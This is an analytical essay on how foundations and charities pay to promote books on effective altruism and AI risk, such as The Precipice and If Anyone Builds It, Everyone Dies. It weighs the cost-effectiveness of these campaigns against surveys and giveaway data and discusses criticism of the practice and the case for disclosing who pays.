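Neither Ord nor his publishers appear to have released a sales figure for *The Precipice*, so it is hard to tell whether the good reviews brought in many readers or how much the lost tour mattered. Ord was a trustee of the charity that received the money for the promotion, but he had no royalties to gain from it because he signed over his whole advance and all his royalties to charities that work to protect humanity's long-term future.

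## How paying for book promotion works and what it achieves

A foundation that pays for book publicity funds a publicist, or a charity that hires one. The publicist sends advance copies to editors, producers and podcast hosts and suggests interviews or extracts. Some of these people cover the book, part of their audience buys it, and some of the buyers read it. The foundation hopes that a few readers will then change their careers, their donations or, if they work in government, a policy. Most people drop out at every step, so the benefit comes mainly from a handful of readers whom the foundation will probably never identify.

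Publicity can also spread a book's ideas to people who never read it. Someone may learn the main argument of *The Precipice* from a long interview with Ord, for example. Counting readers misses this effect, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

### What an outside publicist adds

A publisher's publicists divide their time among many titles. An outside firm can spend more hours on one book, approach more outlets and keep promoting it after the publisher has moved on to the next season's books. The firm can't promise coverage, because journalists decide what to cover.

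In *I spent $44,000 launching my book*, Chan describes how uneven the results can be. Chan paid a PR agency $24,000 for four months, and the agency's big success was an hour on Tamron Hall's television show. Another agency took $10,000 to arrange speaking engagements in exchange for bulk orders, arranged none, and refunded only part of the fee. A short promotional video that Chan was proud of got views but didn't sell books.

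At Chan's rate of $6,000 a month, the $17,000 for *Human Compatible* would have bought just under three months of an agency's time, and the $38,350 for *The Precipice* a little over six. That rate comes from one author's bills and may not be typical.

### Why promote books when most of them fail?

In 2015, when at least four books about effective altruism were due to appear within a year, the Centre for Effective Altruism's outreach team took a leading role in promoting two of them, Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. The team learned from talking to dozens of authors and publishing professionals that the median professionally published book probably sells fewer than 1,000 copies, while a few sell hundreds of thousands or even millions. The team thought the small chance of such a success justified the effort.

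The team estimated the sales publishers expected by working backwards from the authors' advances. The estimates for average lifetime sales were about 20,000 copies for Singer's book, 60,000 for MacAskill's and 300,000 for *Strangers Drowning* by the journalist Larissa MacFarquhar. These figures were rough because the team knew only MacAskill's advance exactly, and a bidding war had affected it. Rare bestsellers also raise such averages, so the team expected that each book would typically sell far fewer copies.

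Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later joined CEA's board, suggested a simple model of how a few books get so far ahead. Five books come out together and one person buys each. Every later buyer copies a randomly chosen earlier buyer, so a book with an early lead tends to keep it. Each book's expected market share is 20%, but actual shares vary widely by chance. In the long run, a book's share follows a Beta(1, 4) distribution, which gives it a 1 in 16 chance of taking more than half the market.

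Now suppose marketing wins one of the books a second early buyer. That book's distribution becomes Beta(2, 4), its expected share rises to a third, and its chance of taking more than half the market triples to about 19%. A small early push can therefore help a lot. But the promoted book still falls short of half the market four times out of five, and about a third of its successes would have happened without the push. Nobody could tell from the sales figures which successes those were.

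The team modeled differences in book quality by letting readers recommend some books more often than others. Marketing then mattered less than quality, because marketing only improves a book's starting position, while quality adds to its advantage with every new recommendation.

The team admitted that it would not be very confident afterwards whether its work had made a difference, unless a book hardly sold, in which case the marketing clearly couldn't have done much. Even strong sales could be hard to attribute to the marketing. For example, a tweet by Elon Musk was one of the main drivers of sales of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI. Bostrom's institute had sent dozens of copies to influential people, including Musk, but Musk might have heard about the book from someone else.

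### Pre-orders and bestseller lists

In 2022, MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, which makes the case for longtermism to general readers. Months before the August launch, he told effective altruists that pre-ordering it was probably the most valuable thing they could do to help.

The *New York Times* counts pre-orders as first-week sales, so several months of orders count in a single week, which gives the book a better chance of reaching the bestseller list. MacAskill cited a 2004 study which found that a place on the list raised first-year sales by 13% or 14% on average, and by 57% for first-time authors. He had already published a book, so he could probably expect something closer to the lower figure.

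Early orders also affect how many copies are printed. The publisher had planned the very small print run typical of a philosophy book, and a reprint can take more than a month. *Superintelligence* had run low on stock and lost some momentum. In comments on the page *Order the recent TIME Magazine issue about effective altruism*, the coordinator of MacAskill's advertising said that large orders for events and university reading groups helped persuade the publisher to print more.

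Those bulk orders were a minority of sales, and they don't help a book up the bestseller list. To climb the list, the campaign wanted what it called "organic" sales, meaning orders of 20 or fewer copies from individual accounts. A commenter on the EA Forum imagined a website that would refund people for up to ten copies each. Another had already warned that bestseller status was not worth any risk to the movement's reputation. That warning was right, because refunds would make a book's place on the list depend on the movement's money, while an early order from someone who wants the book only makes the sale happen sooner. There is no sign that the campaign offered refunds.

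The campaign for William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* also bought advertisements and won extensive coverage. In his review of the book, Scott Alexander listed the New Yorker, the BBC, The Atlantic and several well-known podcasts, and attributed the coverage to a well-funded and well-organized movement. That seems plausible, but MacAskill was already a prominent philosopher and would have had some of this attention anyway.

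### Whether readers credit books

Several surveys have asked people in effective altruism what influenced them. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people doing or interested in longtermist work. Zabel, who had investigated the grants for *The Precipice*, managed the project. The survey was invitation-only, and most invitations went to people whose careers Open Philanthropy and its advisers considered especially promising. Open Philanthropy offered $200 for completing the questionnaire, which took about three hours, and 217 of the 242 people invited completed it.

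In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose reports that respondents gave 20–30% of the credit for increasing their expected impact to books, blog posts and other written content, 60–70% to organizations, and 10–20% to groups and discussion platforms. When Rose used a different question that also let people credit personal conversations, the share for written content fell to about 15%. The works of Singer, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, did consistently well, and some individual authors seemed to have had as much influence as organizations.

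This is encouraging for anyone who funds books, but the survey came too early to test *The Precipice*, which had been out for only six months when it began. Rose thought most of the influences the survey captured dated from 2015 to 2018, and that people typically took two to four years after first hearing the ideas to become involved enough to be invited. The respondents were also mostly people who had become involved, so the survey was unlikely to include those who read a book and lost interest or found it off-putting.

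The broader *EA Survey 2020*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, had roughly 2,200 respondents. Asked to choose up to three factors that had most increased their ability to do good, 21.5% chose books, slightly more than chose the 80,000 Hours podcast but far fewer than the 38.7% who chose personal contacts. Books came third, after 80,000 Hours and personal contacts, when people named what had changed their minds or taught them something important in the past year. *The Precipice* came out during that year, but the category covered every book on effective altruism. Only 19 people mentioned books or articles in the written comments, with *The Precipice* among the examples.

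Later surveys don't isolate the book's influence either. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 58.0% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, and 44.0% said the same of personal contact. Alexander's blog had introduced more than a third as many people to effective altruism as all other books, articles and blogs combined. So Ord's publicist chose well in approaching Alexander about *The Precipice*, although many of the blog's readers would already have known about the movement.

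### Free copies

A giveaway doesn't depend on journalists, and the funder knows how many copies went out and can ask the recipients later what they did. But most recipients are already interested in the subject, as with the copies for the Stanford conference, while a newspaper review can reach people who have never heard of it.

80,000 Hours gives away books to attract newsletter subscribers. In an earlier offer, new subscribers could choose *The Precipice*, *Doing Good Better* or the charity's own career guide. Its current page for *The Precipice* still offers new subscribers a free copy, which a partner called Impact Books mails to them. Subscribers then get research, job openings and news from Ord, so the book begins a longer effort to influence their careers.

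80,000 Hours estimated from past data that about 1 in 300 of its newsletter subscribers had made a career change it counted as significant. About 1 in 10,000 had made one of the changes it thought might have the largest impact.

A hypothetical example shows what these rates would imply. Suppose someone had spent the whole $38,350 on free copies of *The Precipice*, at $15 each including delivery:

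- $38,350 ÷ $15 ≈ 2,550 copies
- 2,550 ÷ 300 ≈ 8.5 significant career changes
- $38,350 ÷ 8.5 ≈ $4,500 per change

At the stricter rate of 1 in 10,000, the same money would produce about a quarter of one career change, or $150,000 for each.

The true cost of redirecting a career could easily be ten times higher than $4,500. A commenter from 80,000 Hours pointed out that the 1 in 300 figure is only a correlation and that the charity was unsure how many of the changes the newsletter had caused. People often subscribe because they are already thinking about a new career. If nine in ten of those who changed careers would have done so anyway, each extra change costs $45,000.

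The rate also applies to newsletter subscribers, who stay subscribed for more than six years on average by the commenter's estimate, rather than to people who receive one book. Some of those who sign up for the free copy unsubscribe soon afterwards. But the figure includes only changes that had already happened, so it leaves out subscribers who would make one later.

Evidence from other giveaways is inconclusive. By 2019, an effective altruism group in New Zealand had given away more than 900 copies of *Doing Good Better*, and one of its organizers had begun to worry that this worked less well than first thought. A London group found that people who took books at its events seemed to become more engaged, but it apparently had no comparison group. If more people ask for a book than there are copies, an organizer could run a better test by choosing the recipients at random and surveying everyone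 a year later. A book launch can't be tested this way because it happens only once.

### The campaign for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The biggest recent campaign for a book on AI risk was for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the race to build superintelligent AI. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares asked supporters to pre-order the book, for much the same reasons as MacAskill. The publishers had said that 10,000 pre-orders would give it a good chance of becoming a bestseller and that 20,000 would be a big deal.

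The *IABIED advertisement design competition* (2025) offered prizes of $1,000 for artwork to advertise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a planned billboard in San Francisco and posters in the subways of Washington or New York. In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), MIRI also offered to support reading groups, possibly with free copies. The Center for AI Safety, a separate non-profit, tried to keep in touch with the book's readers by inviting them, on a page called *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters*, to join its newsletter.

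MIRI paid for at least part of the book's launch campaign with donors' money. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, wrote in a comment under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* that funding MIRI had led to the book and the campaign. When asked for a breakdown of spending by project, Sabien said that MIRI doesn't publish exhaustive breakdowns because it wants the freedom to try unusual things. MIRI (2025) said only that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million on all its work in 2025, so its share of the campaign that year must have cost less than that.

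Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). He gave it after the book's launch, so the donation is not evidence that he paid to promote the book.

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with its authors drew millions of views. MIRI also said that several members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. However, MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence.

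In a small study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk on the book's argument. Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

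Estimates changed most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Surveying the same people before and after the talk is useful, but there was no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree because the second survey came straight after the talk. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted or led anyone to act.

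### Criticism and disclosure

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, objects to this kind of promotion altogether. In *Selling "longtermism"*, published in Salon, Torres argued that effective altruists use marketing and PR to make a radical ideology look mild. The best evidence for this is MacAskill's own discussion of how to define longtermism. He thought the stronger definition, on which long-run outcomes matter most, was probably right, but he preferred a weaker one, partly because it would appeal to more of the public. Arguing for a modest claim isn't dishonest, but readers who meet only that claim get a milder picture of what the movement's leaders believe.

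Torres also suggested that Ord chose the figure of one in six because it was alarming enough to attract money without seeming hopeless. This is a guess about Ord's motives, and it doesn't account for the separate estimates behind the total, though those rest heavily on judgement.

Elsewhere, Torres cited an unnamed source for the claims that MacAskill's team had suggested a $10 million ceiling for promoting *What We Owe the Future* and that one PR firm received $12,000 a month. The suggested ceiling doesn't show how much the team spent. A year of the firm's fees would come to $144,000, about 1.4% of that ceiling.

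There is a good answer to Torres's charge of manipulation. Publishers promote books all the time, and foundations routinely pay to spread ideas they think important. Even a forum commenter who thought MacAskill's book was badly confused about AI considered it reasonable for an author who believed in a book to spend heavily on marketing. Publicists also can't control what reviewers write, and several reviewers of *The Precipice* had serious criticisms. These points are less convincing about fairness, because editors have limited space and a movement with billionaire donors can compete for it more easily than its critics can.

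Disclosure would help a little. Open Philanthropy published both of its January 2020 grants, but someone reading a review or listening to an interview has no reason to search a foundation's website. Journalists know that somebody pays the publicist who contacts them, but the public mostly doesn't know who. When the money comes from a foundation with a view on the subject, the author could mention it in the acknowledgements or on the book's website.

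80,000 Hours rightly discloses on its giveaway page for *The Precipice* that Ord is one of the charity's trustees. But the page also carries praise from Russell and Singer without mentioning that Open Philanthropy paid to publicize Russell's book too, or that CEA had helped promote Singer's. Their praise may be sincere, but both authors have had help from the same small network.
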